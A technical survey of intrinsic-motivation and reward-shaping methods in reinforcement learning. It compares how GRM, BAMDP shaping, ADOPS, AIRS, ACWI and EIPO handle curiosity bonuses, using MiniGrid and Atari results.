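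Generalized reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward. A matching function sets what share of each bonus to subtract at each step. The shares for any one bonus must add up to 1, and none may be subtracted before the agent receives that bonus. Forbes and colleagues tested a version that subtracts the whole bonus D steps later, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. With D = 0 the bonus cancels out immediately, and with a very large D the method becomes PBIM. They prove that every potential-based reward satisfying their condition can be written as a case of GRM.

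According to Forbes and colleagues, a bonus that always cancels out can still help because the agent takes time to learn that it does. The agent receives the bonus at once and the offsetting penalty later, so it follows the bonus while it explores and learns to disregard it afterwards.

The main test was DoorKey, a grid game where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was λ/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s in the current episode. Because the counts reset each episode, the bonus could reward stalling throughout training. These are the results with λ = 0.025 and γ = 0.995 after 10 million steps of PPO training. "Normalized" means the researchers subtracted the average bonus at each step so that the agent would not learn to treat the end of an episode as bad.

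| Agent | Steps before convergence (millions) | Episode length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | never | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalized | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalized | 1.67 | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalized | 1.19 | 38.0 |

With the plain bonus, the agent learned to reach the goal but took longer than it needed to, and all four versions of GRM removed most of the delay. PBIM without normalization also guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but the agent trained with it learned nothing. The published spread was measured across 16 copies of the game running in parallel, so it is little guide to how much separate training runs would differ.

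### Treating knowledge as part of the state

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) argue in *BAMDP Shaping* that taking the bonus back at the end of an episode is inappropriate if the bonus measures the value of information, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next episode.

Their alternative starts by describing the problem as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the state combines the agent's physical situation with its whole history of observations, actions and rewards. A prior gives the probability of each task the agent might be facing. A policy in a BAMDP chooses actions based on everything observed so far, so it is a learning algorithm, and the optimal policy is the algorithm that explores best for that prior.

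The value of such a state has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet, and the value of information is what the history adds to that. Watching a noisy TV lengthens the history but adds no value, since nothing on the screen helps the agent earn more reward. Searching an empty part of a maze adds value because it leaves less of the maze to search.

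Lidayan and colleagues define the potential φ as a function of the history h and add γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}) at each step. They prove that a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged if and only if it has this form. The result matters most for meta-learning, where an outer program trains the way an agent learns. In their test, an agent had ten pulls on two slot machines that paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. A plain bonus for pulling whichever machine had paid out first produced agents that stuck with that machine too long. Using the number of these pulls as a potential instead sped up training and still led to the best strategy.

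Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a further condition, because the history carries over from one episode to the next. At the end of an episode the term γ^N·φ(h) is left over, and a policy that learns more in that episode makes it larger. Lidayan and colleagues therefore require that φ has an upper limit and never falls during training, which means it must eventually level off. Once φ can rise by no more than some small ε, no policy can gain more than ε from the bonus, so the best policy for the sum is within ε of the best for the task. Until then, the bonus still rewards the agent for learning.

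They illustrate this with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9 and 40 levers tried, a new lever adds 0.9·41 − 40 = −3.1 and an old one adds 0.9·40 − 40 = −4, so trying a new lever is better by 0.9 on that step. The bonus on every later step is then 0.1 lower, which adds up to 0.9 after discounting and cancels the gain. Once the agent has tried all 100, every lever gets the same bonus, −10. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without one and still settled on the right lever. Agents given a bonus for varied behaviour kept switching away from it.

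The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If one ends early, the agent has to receive the rest of its added reward at the last step. The theorem also sets no limit on how long φ takes to level off, and in a very large world that could be much longer than training lasts. Prediction error doesn't qualify as a potential, because it goes up and down. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting ICM's bonus into two parts. One is an ordinary state potential, the error of a model that stays fixed during each episode. The other is the best accuracy the learning model has so far reached on a fixed set of examples, which the agent cannot keep raising by watching static.

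### How bonuses changed behaviour in MiniGrid

Scores alone do not show whether a bonus has changed an agent's behaviour. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) compared behaviour directly on five maps from MiniGrid, the collection that includes DoorKey. They used PPO to train seven kinds of agent, with ten runs of each per map. One kind had no bonus, and the others had a count bonus, ICM or an entropy bonus (which pays the agent for keeping its choice of actions random), each with and without GRM. They tuned λ for every map and method. They give conflicting figures for the length of training, but their settings of 1,000 rounds of 128 frames on 16 parallel copies come to about 2 million frames.

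To measure a change in behaviour, they ran each trained agent for 5,000 steps on ten layouts of a map and counted its visits to every square. The policy divergence is the sum of the differences from the counts of the agent without a bonus, divided by 5,000. It is 0 if the two agents spend their time in the same places and 2 if they never visit the same square. The first number in each cell is for the plain bonus and the second is with GRM:

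| Map | Count bonus | Entropy bonus | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DoorKey*, 8×8 | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.48 | 0.31, 0.49 |
| *Empty* | 0.42, 0.79 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.27, 0.32 |
| *FourRooms* | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.76, 0.74 |
| *RedBlueDoors* | 0.50, 0.61 | 0.99, 0.55 | 0.77, 0.63 |

Every bonus changed behaviour noticeably, and GRM brought it closer to the baseline in only five of the twelve comparisons. GRM helped most clearly in *RedBlueDoors*, where the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one. Agents with the entropy bonus learned to ignore the blue door, perhaps because opening it is only sometimes rewarded. With GRM they opened both doors, though they moved erratically. In *FourRooms*, where ICM alone had kept agents searching the first rooms for too long, GRM brought their main routes close to the baseline's. But GRM made the count bonus worse in *FourRooms*, and those agents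 hardly visited the area around the goal.

These numbers are a poor test of the theorem because they compare agents with the baseline, while the theorem concerns the optimal policy. The baseline agents, which had no bonus, were often mediocre, and two of their ten runs failed in the small *DoorKey* and two in *RedBlueDoors*. In *DoorKey*, GRM moved agents with the entropy bonus further from the baseline and onto a better route. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also don't report how much two agents without a bonus differ from each other, so some of the divergence may be chance.

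GRM also had a mixed effect on success. In *RedBlueDoors*, the agent succeeded in all ten runs with the plain count bonus, but in seven with GRM. In a 16×16 version of *DoorKey*, which no agent without a count bonus solved, the agent succeeded in four runs with the plain bonus and six with GRM.

### Learners that stop short of the best policy

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that a guarantee about the optimum may mean little when there isn't enough time or computing power to reach it. But the guarantee covers somewhat more than the optimum. In the three-state chain, the detour is worse than the direct route by 0.171 both with and without F. Lidayan and colleagues prove a general version: in their framework, a learning algorithm that comes within ε of the best shaped return also comes within ε of the best task return. A potential therefore doesn't make a poor policy look good, though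 it can still affect which poor policy a learner gets stuck with.

The reason is that adding F with a fixed potential has the same effect on a learner's updates as using Φ for its initial value estimates, as Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. In the chain, a Q-learner that starts by valuing both moves in A at 1 and both moves in B at 2 makes the same updates as one that starts with all values at zero and receives F.

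A well-chosen potential can make a task trivial. Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value function as the potential when it is known, which in the chain means Φ(A) = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 1. The task reward plus F is then 0 for each correct move, −0.09 for staying in A and −0.19 for going back from B. The agent only has to compare immediate rewards, although a designer who already knew these values would have little need to train it.

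A poorly chosen potential does no harm given unlimited training, but it may not help the agent before then. Lidayan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, where a car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. When they added a plain reward for distance from the bottom of the valley, the car learned to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting that reward. Using the same distance as a potential left the best policy unchanged, but the agent learned no better than without a bonus, possibly because it lost reward every time it rolled back down. They also tried a potential that depended on the agent's history, using a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far. This didn't penalize rolling back, and agents trained with it learned to reach the goal sooner.

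### Whether cancelling the bonus weakens exploration

If GRM subtracts a bonus too soon, the agent may learn that the bonus is worthless before it has found the task reward. But a longer delay requires a larger subtraction, because cancelling a bonus of 1 after D steps means subtracting 1/γ^D. With γ = 0.99, that is about 1.1 after 10 steps, but on the order of 10^19 after 4,500, the longest episode that Burda and colleagues allowed in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

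Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found penalties of about that size when they combined PBIM with RND on this game, the one for which researchers most wanted a curiosity bonus. The agent almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored a point. GRM did best with a delay of a single step, but still scored significantly less than plain RND, which leaves the bias in.

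The team argues that these methods are stricter than necessary. They require the bonus to add up to the same total for every action, but the optimal policy stays the same as long as the bonus never changes which action is best. A bonus that doubles the task reward, for example, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but GRM cannot represent it.

ADOPS keeps separate value estimates for task reward and bonus, and changes the bonus only when it would make a worse action for the task look better. Suppose one action ends the episode with a task reward of 1 and no bonus, and another ends it with a task reward of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.5. The second has the higher sum, 1.3 compared with 1, so ADOPS cuts its bonus to just under 0.2, which brings the sum just below 1. The agent keeps some of the bonus, and the method doesn't require episodes to end. However, an action that is worse for the task by 0.2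 now looks almost as good as the best one, so learners that get only near the optimum are no longer protected from choosing it. The proof that the best policy stays the same assumes that training settles on a policy that no small change would improve, and that the value estimates are accurate.

They are inaccurate early in training, so the researchers also tried a version that starts with the plain bonus and phases the correction in. Over 20 runs each, all the ADOPS variants beat the older invariant methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but only the phased version beat plain RND by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this game as the reason for relaxing the older condition. The phased version applied little correction while the agent was first exploring, which suggests that an agent may do best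 with a biased bonus early on and an invariant one later.

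## Changing the weight on curiosity during training

If a biased bonus helps an agent early in training but harms it later, the obvious remedy is to keep the mixed objective and change λ during training. The simplest methods set λ based only on how much time has passed. Others use the task reward the agent has been earning, the state it is in, or a comparison with a second policy that ignores the bonus.

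### Lowering the weight on a schedule

A common schedule shrinks the weight by the same fraction at every step:

λ_t = λ_0·(1 − κ)^t,

where λ_0 is the starting weight and κ the decay rate. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used λ_0 = 0.05 and κ = 0.000025 for a set of sixteen video games. At that rate the weight halves about every 27,700 steps. Chen and colleagues tried a linear schedule instead, modelled on the way Q-learning agents usually phase out their random moves. (The formula they print rises with time, which must be a slip, since they describe the weight as falling.)

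In the earlier example of a room with an exit and a loop, the agent stays in the room while λ is above 0.5. If λ starts at 5 and halves every 1,000 steps, it drops below 0.5 after about 3,300 steps, and leaving is the best policy from then on. This is true even if the loop shows a noisy TV whose bonus never fades, so a schedule eventually removes the bias whatever caused it.

But suppose the exit is hidden, and the agent needs 10,000 steps of exploration to find it. By then λ is about 0.005, and the bonus is too small to guide the search. A schedule works well only if the designer can predict how long exploration will take, which is usually unknown for a new task. The schedule also lowers λ for the whole environment at once, so an agent that first reaches a new part of a maze late in training earns very little for exploring it.

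Yuan and colleagues tried four decay rates for the curiosity weight on three MiniGrid tasks, and a rate of zero, which keeps the weight constant, worked best. Their method could also switch the bonus off in another way, so this is only weak evidence against schedules. The weight doesn't have to start at its highest. In *ICPO* (2025), a method for training language models, it rises for the first 40 per cent of training and then falls.

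On Atari games, Chen and colleagues found that RND with a decaying weight outperformed plain RND overall. But their decaying version also normalized the task reward, which helps by itself.

### Letting a bandit choose the bonus

A method can also adjust the curiosity bonus based on the agent's performance rather than on elapsed training time. Yuan and colleagues' Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping (AIRS) treats the choice of bonus as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown average payouts. Here the machines are bonuses, and the payout is the agent's estimated task return.

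For the sixteen games, AIRS had four options. Two of them, RE3 and RISE, pay more for an observation the further it is from the most similar ones in the latest batch. RIDE pays for actions that change the scene a lot, but pays less in places the agent has already visited often during the episode. The fourth option is no bonus at all. Before update number k, AIRS picks the option I with the highest value of

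Q(I) + c·√(log k / N(I)).

Q(I) is the average estimated task return over the last ten updates that used this option, N(I) is the number of times AIRS has chosen it, and c is 0.1. The second term is larger for options that AIRS has chosen less often. Suppose that after 100 updates AIRS has chosen "no bonus" 40 times, with an average of 0.70, and RE3 five times, with an average of 0.65. Their scores are 0.734 and 0.746, so AIRS chooses RE3 next despite its lower average.

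The estimates come from a value network with two outputs, one for the mixed reward and one for task reward alone. The bandit uses only the task output, because otherwise a bonus could be selected just for being large. The decay schedule also applies to whichever bonus AIRS has selected.

The sixteen games come from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on new ones, with ten runs per game. AIRS had a 67 per cent chance of outscoring the same learning algorithm without a bonus. Each of the three bonuses did worse overall than no bonus when used throughout training. It therefore mattered that AIRS could also use no bonus, which it did for 34 per cent of training in *BigFish*, 59 per cent in *Miner* and 67 per cent in *Ninja*.

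AIRS didn't always choose the right option. In *Leaper*, agents without a bonus averaged 7.0 on new levels, while AIRS averaged 4.2 and agents with a single bonus averaged between 3.6 and 4.0. AIRS could have matched the 7.0 by never using a bonus.

One reason a bandit may choose badly is that the benefits of exploration come late. AIRS credits each bonus with the task return while that bonus is in use, but a discovery made under one bonus may raise the return only later, when another is in use.

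The starting values may also lock in an early choice. In the published algorithm, every option begins with Q = 0 and N = 1, so an option that has never been chosen scores 0.1·√(log k). This score never exceeds about 0.27 over the roughly 1,500 updates of a Procgen run. If the estimated return of the first bonus tried stays above 0.27, the others are never chosen. This would explain why AIRS used only RE3 in *Chaser* and *StarPilot*, where it scored about the same as agents given RE3 throughout.

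A later comparison by the same group raises the question of how much the bandit's feedback contributes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of combining several bonuses on sixteen MiniGrid and Procgen tasks: adding them, multiplying them, taking the largest, and rotating through them, one per time step. Rotation did best on most tasks, although it ignores the agent's performance. The weight on the combined bonus still followed the preset decay schedule.

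### Giving each state its own weight

Schedules and bandits set one weight for the whole environment at a time. An agent that knows the first room thoroughly and has just entered the second might do better with a low weight in one and a high weight in the other. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, let the weight vary with the state. Their method, ACWI, pays the agent

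r_E + 0.001·w(s)·r_I,

where a small neural network computes w(s), which lies between 0.1 and 2. The weight λ in state s is therefore 0.001·w(s). The bonus is ICM's prediction error, rescaled within each batch of experience, with below-average values set to zero.

The network learns from G, the discounted task return from each step to the end of the episode. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

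L = −corr(w(s)·r_I, G) + 0.001·mean[(log w(s))²].

The first term lowers L when the weighted bonus correlates strongly with the task return that follows, and the second keeps w(s) near 1. The network takes one step to reduce L in each round of training, just before PPO updates the policy.

Suppose a batch contains two kinds of state. In front of a flickering wall, the agent earns a curiosity bonus of 2 and a later task return of 0. Next to a key, it earns a bonus of 1 and a later return of 0.9. If the curiosity weight w is 1 everywhere, the correlation between weighted bonus and return is −1, because the larger bonus goes with the smaller return. If w is 0.1 at the wall and 2 at the key, the weighted bonuses are 0.2 and 2, and the correlation is +1.

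A high correlation doesn't prove that exploring in a state helped. With γ = 0.99 and a final reward of 1, the later return is 0.95 at 5 steps before the reward and 0.37 at 100 steps before it. The network can therefore learn to raise the weight near the goal even if curiosity didn't help the agent reach it.

Nguyen and Nguyen compared ACWI with PPO alone and with ICM at five constant weights, running each method five times on five MiniGrid tasks. They report that ACWI learned faster early in training and varied less between runs on four of the tasks, all of which involve opening doors. They give the results as learning curves, without a table of scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. Some constant weights were competitive on particular tasks, and ACWI's main advantage seems to be that it didn't need separate tuning for each task.

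In two of the door tasks, w(s) started close to 1, spread out into several clusters and ended near its minimum of 0.1. Nguyen and Nguyen interpret this as the agent shifting from exploration to the task. But the loss gives no direct reason for all the weights to fall together, because halving every weight leaves the correlation term unchanged and the other term pulls the weights back towards 1. Something else in training may have caused the decline.

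On the fifth task, a large empty room with a goal somewhere in it, ACWI had no clear advantage, and w(s) stayed near its starting value. G is zero at every step until the agent reaches the goal, so the bonus cannot correlate with it. Until then, ACWI amounts to ICM with a constant λ of about 0.001. This means ACWI cannot adjust the weight before the agent has found any task reward, which is when the agent depends most on curiosity. Nguyen and Nguyen describe the fallback to a near-constant weight as graceful degradation, and it is better than learning from noise.

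AIRS has the same difficulty. When every option has an estimated return of zero, the bandit picks the one it has used least. If one of four options is "no bonus", the agent would therefore spend about a quarter of its search without any curiosity reward.

### Learning the bonus itself

A more ambitious approach is to learn the whole bonus to improve task return. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) uses one network for the policy, with parameters θ, and another for the bonus, with parameters η. Each round first updates the policy in the direction that increases the mixed return, giving new parameters θ′. It then updates the bonus network in the direction that would have made θ′ better at the task.

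The second update uses the chain rule from calculus. The bonus influences task return only through the policy, so the effect of η on task return is the effect of η on θ′ times the effect of θ′ on task return:

∇_η J_E = ∇_θ′ J_E · ∇_η θ′,

where J_E is the expected task return and ∇ denotes a gradient, the rate of change with respect to each parameter.

In a simple one-step task, going right gives a task reward of 1 and going left gives 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, starts with equal chances of going left and right, and has a learning rate of 0.1. The weight λ is 1. If the agent goes right, adding 1 to the bonus for going right would increase the updated parameter θ′ by a further 0.05. Near equal chances, the probability of going right, and so the expected task return, rises by about 0.25 per unit of θ. The gradient of the expected return with respect to this bonus is therefore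 about 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so the bonus goes up. If the agent goes left, the gradient for the left bonus is about −0.0125, so that bonus goes down.

The learned bonus is less like curiosity than like a more informative version of the task reward. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated robots that had to learn to move. They gave the accumulated task reward only every 20 steps, while the learned bonus was available at every step. PPO with the learned bonus beat PPO alone on four of the five robots and did worse on the fifth, *Ant*. A policy trained on the learned bonus alone did about as well as one trained on both rewards on three robots, worse on one and better on one.

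On 15 Atari games, adding the learned bonus to the algorithm A2C raised the score in every game, by more than 10 per cent in nine of them. The comparison favored the new method because Zheng and colleagues searched six values of λ and four values of another setting for each game and reported the best result, while the agents without a bonus used default settings. Learning the bonus therefore didn't remove the need to choose λ. The robot experiments are better evidence because they involved no such tuning for each task.

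The method also doesn't solve the problem of finding the first reward. If the task return in an episode is zero, the estimate of ∇_θ′ J_E is also zero, and the bonus doesn't change. The researchers chose Atari games in which A2C already did well but could still improve, so their results provide little evidence about games like *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A learned drive can itself shift from exploring to exploiting. Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, trained agents over 500,000 short "lives", each consisting of 100 choices between ten slot machines with payouts that were new in that life. One part of the agent learned the payouts from scratch in each life. The other part carried over what it had learned from earlier lives, but received only information about which machines the agent had chosen, not what they paid. The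 agent always averaged the two parts' choice probabilities with equal weight.

The carried-over part learned to spread its choices across the machines at first and then settle on one, presumably because the agent's repeated choices revealed which machine gave the most reward. So the balance between exploring and exploiting changed within each life even though the weight stayed fixed. This required training on many similar tasks, which the designer of a single new task may not have.

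### A constraint on lost task reward

A designer who can't say how much a bonus should count may still be able to say what it must not do, which is to reduce the agent's task return. EIPO, the method of Chen and colleagues, starts from this requirement. It looks for the policy with the highest mixed return among those that earn as much task reward as the best policy trained for the task alone:

maximize J_{E+I}(π) subject to J_E(π) = J_E*,

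where J_{E+I} is the expected mixed return, J_E the expected task return and J_E* the highest possible task return. If several policies are equally good at the task, the bonus decides between them.

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to put a price α on violating it. The agent then maximizes

J_{E+I}(π) + α·(J_E(π) − J_E*).

Since J_E* doesn't depend on the agent's choices, this is the same as training the agent on the reward

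(1 + α)·r_E + r_I.

Dividing by 1 + α shows that using α is equivalent to setting the curiosity weight λ to 1/(1 + α). The weight falls from 1 at α = 0 to 0.1 at α = 9. Chen and colleagues start at α = 0.5, which gives a weight of about 0.67.

The right price depends on J_E*, which nobody knows during training. EIPO uses a second policy as a stand-in. One policy, the mixed policy, learns from both rewards, and the other learns from task reward alone. The rule for changing the price is

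α ← α + 0.005·[J_E(task-only policy) − J_E(mixed policy)].

When the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the bonus counts for less.

In the room with the exit and the loop, suppose the loop's bonus stays at 0.2. At α = 0.5, looping for ever is worth 2 and leaving is worth 1.5, so the mixed policy loops and earns no task reward. The task-only policy leaves at once and earns 1. The difference of 1 raises α by 0.005 at each update, and after 100 updates α reaches 1. Beyond that point leaving is worth more than 2, and the mixed policy leaves as well. If the exit paid 100 instead of 1, the mixed policy would leave from the start and α would not need to change. The price thus adjusts to the scale of the rewards as well as to the bias. (In the experiments, Chen and colleagues also limit the size of each change.)

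The value of α can also fall. The task-only policy is still learning, so a curious policy may find a source of reward before it does, even though no policy can beat the best possible task policy. When that happens, the difference is negative, α falls and the bonus counts for more.

EIPO trains the two policies in alternating stages. In one stage, the task-only policy plays and the mixed policy learns from the data. In the other, the mixed policy plays and the task-only policy learns from what it discovers. Learning from another policy's data is reliable only if the two policies behave similarly, so the algorithm limits how far they can move apart in one update. A stage ends when the gap between the mixed policy's weighted return and α times the task-only policy's return stops moving in the intended direction. Switching stages at every update worked worse, perhaps because neither policy had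 enough time to learn. The algorithm changes α only at the end of a stage in which the mixed policy has been learning.

The policies also share the network layers that process the image, so training one could damage the other. To prevent this, the policy that is playing keeps training on its own reward while the other trains.

### How EIPO performed

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in the grid world where moving dots in a bottom corridor had distracted the RND agents from a reward at the top. EIPO did better than RND and slightly better than training on task reward alone, perhaps because some agents without a bonus never found the reward. For about the first half-million frames α fell, so the bonus gained weight. α levelled off as the agents began to find the reward, and rose after about a million frames.

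On the 61 Atari games, an EIPO run had a 65 per cent chance of scoring higher than a run trained on task reward alone, with a 95 per cent interval from 62 to 67 per cent. The figure for plain RND was 49 per cent. Against the linearly decaying weight, EIPO's chance was 59 per cent. These are average scores from seven of the games, and all the methods with a bonus use normalized task rewards:

| Game | Task reward only | Constant weight | Decaying weight | EIPO |
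|---|---|---|---|---|
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| *Carnival* | 5,019 | 4,513 | 4,791 | 5,534 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |

*Elevator Action* is the clearest case for the constraint. The bonus lowered the score there, and EIPO recovered all of the loss, while decay recovered only some of it and normalizing the rewards very little. In *Venture* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents need a bonus to score much at all, EIPO kept most of the bonus's benefit. In *Gopher*, however, a decaying weight produced more than twice EIPO's score.

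Chen and colleagues also checked whether EIPO had improved easy games at the expense of hard ones. They took the 30 games where RND beat task reward alone and divided each score by that of the agents without a bonus, after subtracting the score of random play. The average was 436 for EIPO and 427 for RND with normalized rewards. *Montezuma's Revenge* accounts for nearly all of both averages, because agents without a bonus averaged 0.2 points there, so even a modest score becomes a ratio of over 10,000. The medians are more informative, at 1.22 for plain RND, 1.13 for EIPO and 1.04 for the decaying weight. EIPO therefore gave up a little of the bonus's benefit in games where it helps, while avoiding most of its harm in the others.

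In most games α rose during training, as it would under a decay schedule, but in some it fell. In *Carnival*, a fall in α late in training accompanied a jump in the score. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent needed more exploration at that point. But the update rule lowers α whenever the mixed policy pulls ahead on the task, so the fall could be a result of the jump as well as a cause. Because α changed differently from game to game, no single schedule would have reproduced EIPO's behaviour across them.

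EIPO also beat the best constant weights that Chen and colleagues found in their six-game search. They attribute this to changing the weight during training, but some of the gain could come from EIPO's use of two policies, because a method with a constant weight has no separate task policy learning from a curious policy's data. They partly addressed this by testing Decoupled RL, which trains separate policies for exploring and for the task. Their version kept the two policies close to each other but had no constraint on task reward. Compared with training on task reward alone, it did no better than RND with normalized rewards. Running EIPO with α held constant would test more directly whether changing the weight explains the gain.

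EIPO's results were weaker with ICM as the bonus than with RND. In six Atari games, using the same starting value of α and the same step size as with RND, EIPO generally kept ICM's gains but only sometimes made up its losses. In *Kaboom*, the screen flashes bright colors when the player dies, so ICM rewards the agent for dying. EIPO reduced the damage without eliminating it. In *Enduro*, it performed poorly with ICM but well with RND. Chen and colleagues point out that EIPO can't turn the bonus off completely, because the weight 1/(1 + α) is above zero for any finite α. A misleading bonus can therefore still affect the agent if it is large enough. They also suggest that the starting α and step size may need to be different for each kind of bonus. If so, EIPO would replace tuning λ with tuning two other numbers, though the same values did work across all 61 games with RND.

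Like the other adaptive methods, EIPO has no guidance before the first task reward. Both policies have a task return of zero during this period, so the difference between their returns gives no basis for adjusting α. How strongly the agent explores at that stage depends on the starting value of α.

### Value estimates learned under the old weight

A designer can change λ instantly, but the agent's value estimates take time to catch up. For a given policy and a single discount factor, the value of a state under the mixed reward is

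V(s) = V_E(s) + λ·V_I(s),

where V_E and V_I are the discounted sums of future task rewards and future bonuses. If λ changes to λ′, an estimate of the mixed value is suddenly wrong by (λ′ − λ)·V_I(s). The error is largest in the states with the largest future bonuses, which are the ones the agent had the most reason to visit.

Suppose an agent has learned, with λ = 5, that going round the loop for ever is worth 10. The weight then drops to 0.4. Looping for ever is now worth only 0.8, so the agent should take the exit and collect 1, but its estimate for the loop is still 10. With a Q-learning rate of 0.1, each turn moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 0.08 plus 0.9 times the current estimate. The first turn lowers it from 10 to 9.91, and the agent goes round about 380 more times before it falls below 1. The reward reflects the new weight from the first turn, so the delay comes entirely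 from the old value estimate.

In algorithms such as PPO, which use the value estimate differently, an old value can make the right action look bad. These algorithms score an action by its advantage, which is roughly the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. With the old value of 10, another turn has an advantage of 0.08 + 9 − 10 = −0.92, and the exit has an advantage of 1 − 10 = −9. Until the value estimate improves, training discourages leaving far more than staying. Using several steps of actual reward reduces this error.

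Raising the weight can cause a longer-lasting error. Suppose λ has been 0.4 for long enough that the agent always leaves, and then rises to 5. One turn of the loop followed by the exit is now worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, but the agent still estimates it at 0.98. If the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, it never tries the loop and never learns about the larger bonus. It needs to make some random moves to discover the change.

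Estimating the value of each reward separately, as Burda and colleagues did for a different reason, largely solves both problems. In the first example, the agent has learned that looping brings 0 in task reward and 2 in bonuses. When λ drops to 0.4, it can recalculate the value as 0 + 0.4·2 = 0.8 and leave at once. In the second example, it has learned that one turn of the loop followed by the exit brings 0.9 in task reward and 0.2 in bonuses. At λ = 5, the value becomes 0.9 + 5·0.2 = 1.9, and the agent tries the loop immediately. The recalculated values still describe the old policy, so the agent has to revise them as its behaviour changes. But if they are exact, switching to the actions with the highest recalculated values never makes the policy worse under the new weight.

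Slower changes also cause smaller errors. With a decay rate of 0.000025 per step, the mixed estimate for the loop would be only about a quarter of one per cent too high, because learning would almost keep up with the schedule. The main danger is a large, sudden change, which can happen when a bandit switches from one bonus to another. AIRS protects its estimate of task return by giving it a separate output, but the output for the mixed reward has to adjust after every switch. Yuan and colleagues attribute AIRS's slow start to inaccurate value estimates, and they warn that different bonuses may interfere with one another and cause learning to collapse. They don't test whether outdated value estimates cause either problem.

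The derivation of EIPO provides more direct evidence. One of its formulas uses the value of the mixed policy under the reward (1 + α)·r_E + r_I, which changes whenever α does. Chen and colleagues found that this value was hard for the network to learn while α kept changing, so they replaced it with the value under r_E + r_I, whose weights stay fixed. This made learning easier, but it means that EIPO solves only an approximation of the constrained problem it was designed for.

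ACWI's weights can change every round and differ between states, so value estimates learned under old weights could be a problem there too. Nguyen and Nguyen write that the value function learns from the combined reward, but the loss in their paper trains it on the task return alone. Changes in the weight would not affect a value function trained that way, but its predictions would leave out the bonus, which would make the policy's training noisier.

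### A comparison with paid and unpaid activity

Psychologists have found a related effect in people, called undermining. In a typical experiment, one group is paid for an interesting task and another isn't. After the payment stops, researchers measure how long each group continues the task by choice. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* explains that undermining occurs when the previously paid group spends less time on the task than the group that was never paid. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites a meta-analysis of 128 studies that found this effect for tangible rewards, more strongly in children than in college students. *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards* reports that praise for competence can instead increase engagement.

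The comparison with artificial agents is only an analogy. Old value estimates would produce the opposite result, because an agent that had learned to expect reward for an activity would keep doing it for too long after the reward stopped. Activity can fall below its original level only if the reward also changes something else. Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, reproduce the human effect with a model in which a planning system and a habit system compete for control, and only the planning system receives a reward for learning. They propose that external rewards shift control towards the habit system, where curiosity has no influence. The agents described above lack this mechanism, because the curiosity bonus reaches the policy by the same route whether or not the agent has received task reward.

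## Separate policies for exploring and for the task

Even when λ changes during training, the agent still has one policy trained on a mixture of two rewards. An agent can instead learn about each reward separately. The simplest way is to keep one policy but estimate the value of each reward separately. A more thorough method trains one policy to explore and another to do the task using the explorer's data, so the final policy is never trained on the bonus.

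### Two value estimates for one policy

The RND agent of Burda and colleagues has a network with two value heads, outputs that separately estimate future task reward and future bonuses. Because a return is a sum of rewards, the agent can add the two estimates even if they follow different rules for counting future rewards. It uses a different discount factor for each reward, and it counts task reward only until the game ends but also counts bonuses from later games.

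Suppose an agent can try a jump that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends the game. The exploration bonuses are worth 10 in the rooms beyond the jump, 7 if the agent stays on the safe side, and 6 if it starts a new game. If bonuses stop counting when the game ends, the jump is worth 0.5·10 + 0.5·0 = 5, and the agent avoids it. If they carry over, the jump is worth 0.5·10 + 0.5·6 = 8, and the agent tries it. Burda and colleagues argue that carrying bonuses over is closer to how people explore games, since a curious player who loses only has to spend time getting back. Task reward can't safely carry over, because an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this for ever.

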